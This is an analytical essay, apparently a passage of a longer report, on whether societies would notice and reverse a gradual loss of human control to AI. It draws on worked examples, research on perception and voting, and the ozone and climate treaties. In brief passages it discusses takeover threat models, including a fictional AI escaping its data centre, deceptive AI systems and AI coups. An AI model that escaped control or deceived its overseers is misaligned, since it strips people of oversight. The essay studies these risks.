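Institutions may also lose the staff who could deal with a slow catastrophe. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo describes officials who know that a slow problem is worse than a visible one but keep assigning their staff to the visible one. Analysts get pulled into one emergency after another, the economist who could have forecast the slow problem leaves, and eventually the institution can't plan ahead even if it wants to. Sahoo simulated adding procedures for contesting AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention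 for high-impact problems. With both safeguards, institutions took 25 to 35 years to decay past recovery instead of 15 to 20. The safeguards only delayed the outcome, at least with the model's borrowed rates of decay.

A survey showing that people worry about AI is therefore evidence against the failure to notice, but has little bearing on the other two. Evidence that going back was still easy would count against all three, so the insurer's week without its claims system is a useful test.

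### A race between willingness and cost

Some invented numbers show how the timing could work. Suppose a country hands most of its public administration to AI. The change does visible harm worth 10 billion in the first year, 20 billion in the second, and so on. Voters will pay as much to go back as the yearly harm they saw $d$ years earlier, where the delay covers the time it takes to measure the harm, argue about its cause and pass a law. Going back would cost 20 billion at the start and 10% more each year, as experienced officials retire. In billions, willingness and cost in year $t$ are

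$$W(t) = 10\,(t-d), \qquad C(t) = 20 \times 1.1^{t}$$

with willingness at zero for the first $d$ years. The country acts in the first year in which willingness is at least as high as cost.

| Year | Cost of going back | Willingness with a 4-year delay | Willingness with a 7-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 47 | 50 (the country acts) | 20 |
| 13 | 69 | | 60 |
| 17 | 101 | | 100 |
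| 21 | 148 | | 140 |
| 25 | 217 | | 180 |

The country goes back in year 9 if the delay is four years, but never does if the delay is seven. With the seven-year delay, it comes closest in year 17, when it is about 1 billion short, and then the gap widens. Everyone in the slower country cares, and by year 25 its voters would pay 180 billion to go back, nearly four times what it would have cost in year 9. A six-year delay would have been just short enough, with the country going back in year 13.

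The cost matters as much as the delay. If the country kept training officials, so that the cost rose by only 5% a year, even the slower voters would act in year 11. This is also a reason not to dismiss safeguards that only buy time, as Sahoo's do, since ten extra years would help a society that needs seven to respond a great deal.

The example assumes that harm grows by equal amounts while cost compounds, which guarantees that cost eventually exceeds harm. If harm compounded faster than cost, the country would always act eventually. The example also treats the country as a single decision-maker with no rivals and assumes that voters respond only to harm they have already seen.

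### Waiting for an alarm

Much of the delay could come from people waiting for a sign that everyone accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about AI as an existential risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such sign would come. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

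Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they act calm while checking how others react, and everyone else is acting calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But it creates common knowledge, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

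Yudkowsky expected people to keep disputing the signs of AGI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. He thought the signs that leading scientists said would convince them, such as seeing how to build AGI with the tools they had, would come too late to be useful. He also doubted that confident experts had any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

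A survey he cites supports the same point. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. For those asked about every *task*, it was 44 years. One commenter thought the order of the questions explained much of the gap, because the first group had just given dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, but the forecasts weren't firm whether or not that explanation is right.

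Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of AGI, but his argument may apply even better to the gradual path. AGI is at least a single thing to look for, whereas a loss of human influence would be spread over redundancies, court rulings and changes in what people read, which all have ordinary explanations. One of the signs he thought would come too late has, in a sense, already appeared. He had said that some scientists would be convinced only by an AI that seemed smart in conversation, and that AGI would already be here by then. A later commenter pointed out that ChatGPT did seem smart in conversation, and asked whether it was therefore AGI or the impression was wrong.

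In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denies that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms don't reliably help people do so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace suspects that alarms work partly by waking people who haven't seen any smoke, and partly through authority or an unbearable noise.

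Without a fire alarm, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, someone else gets up to look, and concern rises gradually. Grace thinks that people usually deal with danger this way, and that some scientists worried about the ozone layer and genetic engineering before any single event had settled the matter.

In the worked example's terms, Yudkowsky expects willingness to stay almost flat until it's too late, while Grace expects it to rise, but more slowly than it should. Grace seems to be right that people can act without an alarm. The 2023 statement on extinction was a deliberate attempt to make concern less embarrassing, and its signatories didn't wait for a disaster. But her examples show only that concern can rise, not that it can rise fast enough to stop a gradual catastrophe. She admits that the process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge".

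Her most useful observation for the gradual path is that people build fire alarms before there is a fire. Someone decides in advance when everyone has to leave, and nobody thinks that person is a coward. A regulator could decide now that insurers must stop automating claims if their staff fail a yearly test of settling them without AI. Nobody would then have to win an argument about human disempowerment when the staff failed. The insurers would still have good reason to lobby against the rule, especially in a year when they expected to fail.

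### Do forecasters underrate the reaction?

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them, a mistake he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's belief that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, and fears about the Year 2000 computer bug.

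Schubert suggests two causes. One is that it's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen *unless* someone acts. He thinks a prediction may even work better as a warning, since everyone knows that someone will act, so a disaster that comes only if nobody does sounds unlikely. If the prediction then frightens people into preventing the disaster, it turns out to be false. The work of Kulveit and colleagues is partly a prediction and partly a warning. They write that disempowerment could come from the natural evolution of current trends, but that it's still possible to intervene.

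When commenters listed disasters that people had failed to avoid, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't easily see whether it is coming.
- They can see it, but more immediate concerns take priority.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
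- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

Apart from speed, this closely resembles the gradual path as its proponents see it. Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to discount predictions of disaster in general, but a weaker reason to discount this one.

The evidence for the bias is also thin. One commenter wanted a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which would be hard to collect. Without one, each side can choose the cases that support its view. When a predicted disaster didn't happen, people may have prevented it, or it may never have been going to happen.

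Barnett applied a similar criticism to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), objecting to "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He discussed a fictional future by Marius Hobbhahn in which an AI system tries to escape from its data centre and the news fades as fast as that of an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills, and would react differently to harm from a new technology that was growing more powerful every year. This challenges the premise that no step is alarming. Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert, since governments had started to respond while AI was still fairly harmless. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful AI models.

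His main worry was that governments would regulate badly, so a society could notice a problem, agree to act and still do the wrong thing. He gives the example of a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks, even where the copying itself was legal, and that may have discouraged research on computer security.

Most of Barnett's confidence concerns dangers on the decisive path, such as deceptive systems and AI coups, though he also expects governments to be sympathetic to fears of human disempowerment. But his example of a problem that might not get solved by default is the slow drift of AI systems' values over the long term, which is closer to the gradual path than to a coup.

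### Resistance, and what it can achieve

Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out opposing feedback, and he goes further than Schubert in expecting open conflict. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution, but mainly to say that a state with AI police could foresee and stop it.

In Jedlička's account, people act on what they believe about a technology and don't have to wait for visible harm, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect very powerful AI, their reaction could change how AI develops before such AI arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". In the worked example, it could remove the delay altogether, because voters would be responding to harm they foresaw.

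He also thinks the people AI displaces may resist better than those displaced by earlier waves of automation, since many are skilled professionals who know how to organise. US film and television writers had already gone on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Psychologists have also found that people often fight to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. These revolts show that people resist, which supports his case against scenarios without any opposition. But they did little to stop the machines, and Jedlička calls the direct impact of such revolts "often short-lived". At the time, employers still needed workers and the government still needed soldiers. If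 Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, later protesters would have less of it than the Luddites had.

The timing of resistance may matter as much as its strength. Suppose that in the slower of the two invented countries, a protest movement raises willingness by 20 billion for a single year. If the protest happens in any year from 11 to 23, the country goes back. In year 10 the same protest falls just short, and from year 24 it's too late. So a movement could fail early, conclude that protest was useless, and give up shortly before it would have worked.

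Resistance would also have opponents. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their employees and everyone else whose living depends on the technology. The premise that each step benefits those who take it implies that such a bloc would form and grow as AI spread. He also accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen what it opposed, delaying change for decades or fixing a society's path permanently. Societies have often corrected themselves in the past, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well.

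His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", but AI is spreading at different speeds under different laws. Jedlička expects the European Union's tradition of protecting workers to soften the shock there, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how people use AI. If even one large country kept people in charge, other countries could learn from it and perhaps hire its workers.

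Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such a country would fall behind. How far behind matters a lot. If two countries start equal and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%, the second economy is about 2.4 times as large after 30 years. Plenty of countries stay independent beside a neighbour whose economy is larger than theirs by much more than that. But AI might make the difference in growth far greater, and the faster-growing country might gain an advantage in weapons as well as wealth.

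Jedlička makes a strong case that a society would resist sliding into disempowerment. He does less to show that the resistance would succeed, and he doesn't claim that it would. His own list of mechanisms includes lock-in, where early choices become difficult to reverse because everyone has built around them, as happened with the width of railway tracks. That is another reason to expect going back to get harder every year.

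### Does slowness help?

A sudden takeover would leave little time to learn from mistakes, so a gradual path might seem safer. Barnett expects AI to improve continuously and noticeably over years, which would give people time to learn about the risks, demonstrate failures and adjust the rules. He thinks Yudkowsky's argument about alarms was based on a scenario in which a small team builds a powerful AI in a basement and the world sees almost nothing until the end.

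A longer process also offers more chances to stop it. If a society had a 5% chance each year of acting decisively, the chance that it would do so within 30 years would be

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

But this assumes that the chance of success is the same every year. If it started at 5% and shrank by a tenth each year as objectors lost leverage, the total chance would be only about 38% after 30 years and would level off at about 40%.

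Slowing the change also helps in the worked example if the delay stays the same. When the speed of change is halved for the country with the seven-year delay, harm grows by 5 billion a year and the cost of going back grows by 5% a year. The country then acts in year 16, whereas before it never acted. But if the delay also doubles, to 14 years, the country again fails to act, and the same failure just takes longer.

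The delay before anyone acts might well be longer if the catastrophe is gradual. Part of the delay is the time a parliament needs to pass a law, which doesn't depend on how fast AI is changing. The rest is the time people take to realise that anything is wrong, which could grow if each year looks much like the one before.

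## Do people notice slow change?

People who worry that a slow danger will go unnoticed often tell the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but, if placed in cool water that gradually warms, stays in until it dies. Real frogs mostly don't behave like this. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. Two other researchers reported in the 1870s that healthy frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough, in one case about 0.12 °C a minute. In a 2018 experiment with somewhat faster heating, in a dry container, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs got out. Whatever frogs do under very slow heating, their behavior isn't evidence about people, who can measure gradual changes and warn each other.

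### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Weather is a better test because researchers can compare the temperatures people lived through with what they said at the time. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week, and took a high count as a sign that people found the temperature remarkable. Then they checked whether the count depended on how often similar temperatures had occurred in that county at that time of year over the previous 15 years.

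People at first posted more when a cold season was unusually cold, but after more than five years of the same cold, they no longer remarked on it. The pattern for humid heat was similar, though less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

People may have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners, which could be good news. To test this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. The posts therefore suggest that the temperatures still bothered people after they had stopped finding them surprising.

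A moving baseline like this has an odd consequence. Suppose the temperature rises by $r$ degrees a year and people compare each year with their experience from, on average, $L$ years before. The change they perceive is

$$\text{perceived change} = r \times L$$

If temperatures rise by 0.05 degrees a year and people's baseline for normal lags by an average of four years, the current year always seems 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after 50 years, when the true change is 2.5 degrees. People with such a baseline respond to the speed of a change and hardly at all to its total size. Moore and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using climate projections for a high-emissions future. They found that 26% of years in this century would seem cooler than normal when measured against the moving baseline.

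Someone may stop tweeting about the heat and still believe in climate change, and Moore and colleagues made only a first attempt to connect tweets with belief. They also studied average temperatures, and think people may get used to floods, storms and wildfires less easily.

Whether the same thing happens with AI depends on which change people need to notice. AI's abilities are growing so fast that even people with short memories can notice the change. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than 100-fold in four years, and companies publicize each advance. The loss of human influence could be much slower, and no one announces it. If people's share of important decisions fell by one percentage point a year, someone comparing the present with four years earlier would always see a drop of four points, even after the total drop had reached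 50.

The four-year lag comes from research on weather, and the figure for AI might be quite different. People who use a tool every day could get used to it within weeks. The method Moore and colleagues used would suit this question well. Researchers could measure how long people keep remarking on a new AI ability, or on a type of AI fraud, and check separately whether its effects on them had faded.

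### Seeing a jump where there is none

How people learn about a slow change also affects how serious they think it is. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told American participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake that people skated on. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

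Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. In the final sample of 766 people, the average rating was 7.5 among those who saw the lake graph and 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The difference was slightly larger, at 0.49 standard deviations, in a second experiment with 235 people and records from five real lakes.

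Liu and colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no record makes a steady trend look like a sudden shift. They asked another 392 people whether they could see a point where the pattern changed. None of the graphs contained one, but 73% of those shown the lake record thought they saw one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. A statistical model built to find such points made a similar mistake. A small rise in temperature can pass for ordinary variation, but a lake that used to freeze and no longer does looks fundamentally different. Emotion may also explain part of the effect, at least when the trend is hard to see, since "did not freeze" sounds sadder than "above 29 °F".

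These results give the frog story only modest support. People who saw the gradual record still gave the town 6.6 out of 10, and in a further experiment both kinds of graph raised concern compared with no climate information. But participants saw 80 years at a glance, which gave them an advantage over someone living in the town, who would get one new data point each winter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they don't know whether the effect lasts beyond a single sitting.

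News about AI's abilities often comes in yes-or-no form, such as whether a computer has beaten the world chess champion, but measures of human control usually don't. A chart of the percentage of claims that an insurer settles automatically would show a slow rise over years and might worry nobody. A record of whether the staff could still do the work without AI would switch abruptly from "yes" to "no", which is harder to ignore. But the abrupt change might be an illusion, and people who learned that campaigners had chosen the format to alarm them could reasonably trust the campaigners less. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of graph where possible.

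### What newcomers take for granted

Some slow changes last longer than a career, so nobody remembers the whole change. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation treats the conditions it first knew as normal, so as fish stocks decline, people judge them against a lower standard.

According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73% of the older fishers who used beach nets in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, recognised one species of shark as overfished. Beginners also saw that there were few of these sharks, but they thought the species was naturally rare there, which gave them no reason to fish less.

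Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages saw changes in nature. The studies contained 77 measures, of which 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. If the 13 unclear results count as failures, the figure falls to 71%.

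The pattern is consistent, but the method was crude. Soga and Gaston counted which way each result pointed, regardless of its size or statistical significance. All the studies compared young and old people at one moment rather than following the same people over time. Some older people may also remember the past as better than it was, although most of the studies took place where the environment had declined. About 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, who have more reason than most to watch nature closely.

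Daily contact with a place doesn't guarantee that people notice it changing, either. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, surveyed 1,018 people in a new district of Harbin, China, where the river had deteriorated and then partly recovered. Official records show 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The researchers compared people's answers with such records and found that direct contact with nature mostly hadn't given them an accurate picture. People who took an interest in local nature and spent longer on each visit were more accurate, and those who relied on media such as television were less accurate.

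The Harbin survey gives reason to doubt that using AI every day will make people notice what it is doing to society. Frequent users will probably be the first to notice when a chatbot gets better or worse, but they can ask it for advice each morning without learning anything about who makes decisions at the ministry of finance.

Shifting baselines might seem too slow to matter for AI, since a generation takes decades and AI changes in months. But a workplace can replace its "generation" much faster. If a fifth of an insurer's staff leave each year, only about a third of those who remember working without AI will still be there after five years:

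$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The new staff would not remember losing control over claims, because the system was already settling claims when they started. Unlike the fishers, an office can keep written records of how it used to work, but these help only if somebody reads them.

### Growth that compounds

Even people who notice a change can misjudge where it is going. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity will get when it grows by a constant percentage, often because people extend it in a nearly straight line. In the 1970s, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers and curves that grew exponentially, and the guesses fell far short of what the pattern implied.

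Suppose an AI agent can complete a task that takes a person one hour, and the length of task it can complete doubles every seven months. The table compares this growth with the forecast of someone who has watched the first doubling and expects the length to increase by another hour every seven months.

| Months from the start | Task length if it keeps doubling | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
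| 7 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 35 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 70 | 1,024 hours | 11 hours |

After 14 months the forecast is only an hour short, which would be easy to attribute to chance, but after 70 months it is off by a factor of more than 90.

The bias may do more damage when people estimate how hard it will be to change course. In the earlier example of a country that hands its administration to AI, the cost of going back rises by 10% a year. In year 5 it is about 32 billion, roughly 3 billion more than the year before. An official who expected it to keep rising by that amount each year would predict about 91 billion for year 25, but the actual cost would be 217 billion. Even a careful, well-informed official could therefore greatly underestimate the cost of waiting.

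However, a low forecast isn't always a sign of bias. Growth often slows down, and someone who expects a shortage of chips or electricity to slow AI progress may understand the arithmetic well. Experts can also avoid this bias by plotting growth on a scale where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. That helps less with the spread of dependence on AI, which has to be measured before anyone can plot it.

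### Do voters reward prevention?

Noticing a danger in time is little use if politicians lose by acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this by combining US county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disaster damage and federal disaster spending. The spending covered relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences.

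Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. When relief rose from \$1 to \$10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about \$15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of \$3.05 billion a year on relief and \$195 million on preparedness.

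Voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won the president's party no extra votes, even though it came just as promptly. Short-sightedness therefore explains the data less well than a tendency to notice only personal benefits. Most preparedness spending also benefits whole communities, so people may overlook it because none of the money goes directly to them.

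Later studies disagree about whether voters care about disaster prevention. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024), a study of French municipalities, found that prevention plans reduced the damage disasters did to local budgets but didn't help the incumbents who adopted them. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) describes a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also said how likely they were to vote for imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief.

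Both results can be true, because the survey told people what each governor had done. In real elections, voters see the relief effort after a flood but seldom hear about a flood that a dam prevented. Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums, where voters have the proposal in front of them. Voters approved 82% of the 11 referendums that dealt only with disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but the results are evidence against the idea that people simply don't want prevention.

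Politicians may also have misread their voters. According to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research on state legislators, these politicians typically assume that the public cares more about relief. Voters do reward relief, but the effect fades. The political scientists Bechtel and Hainmueller estimate that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods gained the main governing party 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year. About a quarter of the gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009.

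Some AI policies resemble disaster relief and others resemble disaster preparedness. Payments to people who have lost their jobs to AI would go to individuals, who would know that the government had helped them. Training officials to do work that AI already does more cheaply would benefit everyone a little, but would look wasteful in any year when nothing went wrong. If voters treat AI as they have treated floods, governments will find the payments easier to defend than the training, even though payments do nothing to preserve people's ability to take decisions back from AI.

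## How have societies handled earlier slow-moving dangers?

Governments have sometimes paid for prevention without waiting for voters to reward it. In September 1987, the United States and about two dozen other countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before anyone had proved that these chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Societies have responded less strongly to climate change and to antimicrobial resistance, the spread of germs that drugs no longer kill.

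| | Ozone depletion | Climate change | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1974 | 1896 | 1945 |
| What made it visible | A "hole" over Antarctica | Heatwaves, fires and floods, which also have other causes | Very little |
| Who pays for action | A few chemical firms and their customers | Almost everyone who uses energy | Patients, farmers and drug companies |
| Main response | Binding cuts | Pledges that each country sets for itself | Voluntary targets |
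| Harm | An ozone hole every year until about the 2060s | About 1.4 °C of warming so far | Over a million deaths a year |

### Ozone: a treaty based on a theory

CFCs seemed ideal for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and non-toxic. They had passed the usual industrial safety tests, which didn't cover effects high in the atmosphere. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules.

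The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, and world production stopped growing for several years. Albritton, an atmospheric scientist who took part in the treaty talks, writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that for a while the problem looked like it might resolve itself. Then production began rising again by several percent a year, which he names as one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived.

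In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Chlorine there had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, but above that level ozone collapsed. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, concludes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that environmental damage doesn't always come with convenient early warnings. He also tells a famous story that satellites had missed the ozone hole because their computers discarded such low readings as errors, but Gavin (2017) points out in *What did NASA know?* that this story may be wrong.

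Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It froze CFC production and use at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20% and, by 1999, 50%. Scientists had told the negotiators that 3% annual growth in emissions would destroy about 10% of the world's ozone within 75 years, while a freeze would limit the loss to about 2%. They also said that CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so a modest cut soon would achieve more than a drastic one later. By a rough calculation, if emissions fell by half at once and stayed there, the total over 75 years would be about the same as if they grew by 3% a year for 25 years and then stopped completely.

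### Did the hole bring about the treaty?

The ozone hole is often the first example people give of a focusing event that worked. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* takes this view, saying that international regulation had made little progress before the hole was discovered. The dates fit, since the discovery came 11 years after the theory of ozone depletion and only two years before the Montreal Protocol.

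But governments had already adopted a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the British report. And the negotiators in Montreal didn't use the ozone hole as an argument for the treaty. Albritton recalls that this was because scientists hadn't agreed on its cause. Benedick says most scientists considered it an anomaly because it didn't fit their models. It may still have frightened people who never mentioned it in a meeting.

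Industry interests, along with the ozone hole, help explain why countries agreed to limit CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already lost its American spray-can market, while European firms were still selling to theirs. In 1986 a company spokesman, quoted in Environmental History's *This Day in History*, claimed there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The important word is probably "unilateral", because a treaty would bind DuPont's European rivals too. Later that year American producers publicly supported international limits.

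When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, substitutes for CFCs mattered mainly as a future possibility. European governments and firms insisted during the talks that substitutes didn't exist or cost too much. DuPont had said it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. Benedick credits the treaty with prompting the burst of invention that followed.

The ozone treaty was also a bargain, at least for the United States, so the government needed little persuading. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, comparing ozone and climate policy in 2007, cited an official estimate that American cuts would bring the country about \$1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated cost was \$21 billion.

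The ozone hole had a clearer effect after the 1987 treaty was signed. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs had caused the collapse over Antarctica. DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. So the hole probably wasn't necessary for a treaty, but without it the cuts might have stayed far too small. David Fahey, who co-chairs the treaty's scientific panel, compares the 1987 deal to a brake pedal that only makes a car crash "at a slightly slower speed", in CPR's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017).

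### Decisions on a timetable

Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol quickly because it already required them to reassess its controls at least every four years, using reports from standing panels of experts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists seven rounds of changes between 1990 and 2016. Most of them followed a scheduled review rather than a new disaster.

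The last of these, the Kigali Amendment, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. With it, an institution built to address ozone loss took on part of another slow danger, climate change. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Monitoring compliance with a treaty matters as much as negotiating it. When emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, turned out to be higher than they should have been, scientists traced at least half of the excess to one region, and emissions then fell substantially. But the monitoring network has gaps, so scientists can't tell whether all the excess emissions have stopped. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on \$695 million to help poorer countries comply over the next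 three years, but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, may revise these dates. One threat to the recovery is an exemption for ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use to make other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would leak and that their use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues,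 2026) estimates the leakage at 3.6% and reports that use is rising, which could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

Comparing the ozone hole from one year to the next does not reliably show this recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

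### Climate change: institutions without binding cuts

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. In 1979 a US scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 3 °C of warming, a figure that has held up well. The issue reached the front pages in the hot, dry summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun.

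The ozone talks influenced the international response to climate change. In 1987 Benedick recommended that the United States propose a formal international body to assess climate science. Some officials who usually opposed environmental policy liked the idea because they thought it would give governments more control over the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

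The IPCC found that greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990, though growth had slowed from 2.1% a year in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s. The UN Environment Programme reported in November 2025 that emissions rose by another 2.3% in 2024, to the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The same report projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, or 2.3–2.5 °C if countries kept all their pledges. At the time of the Paris Agreement, the projections were 3–3.5 °C, so expected warming has fallen by about half a degree, or more if the pledges are kept. Some of that drop comes from cheaper solar power, wind power and batteries, and from the policies that helped make them cheap.

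Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* describes how the scientists who found the ozone hole have contrasted the response to it with the deadlock in climate talks. The difference probably has more to do with how hard it is to replace the source of the harm than with how visible the harm is. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, whereas fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them involves nearly every industry. Climate change has also produced far more frightening pictures than ozone depletion ever did, even if people get used to warmer weather within a few years.

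The Paris Agreement requires new pledges every five years, but each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. New pledges were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only about a third of the parties had submitted or announced one.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has more force. The government must set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, usually about 12 years ahead, and an independent committee reports to Parliament on progress every year. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them. Neither ruling was a response to a flood or heatwave. British emissions in 2024 were less than half their 1990 level, but the Act doesn't account for the whole drop, since emissions were falling before it passed and some factories had moved abroad. A later parliament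 can repeal the Act, and in 2025 the Conservative Party promised to do so.

### Antimicrobial resistance: deaths without an event

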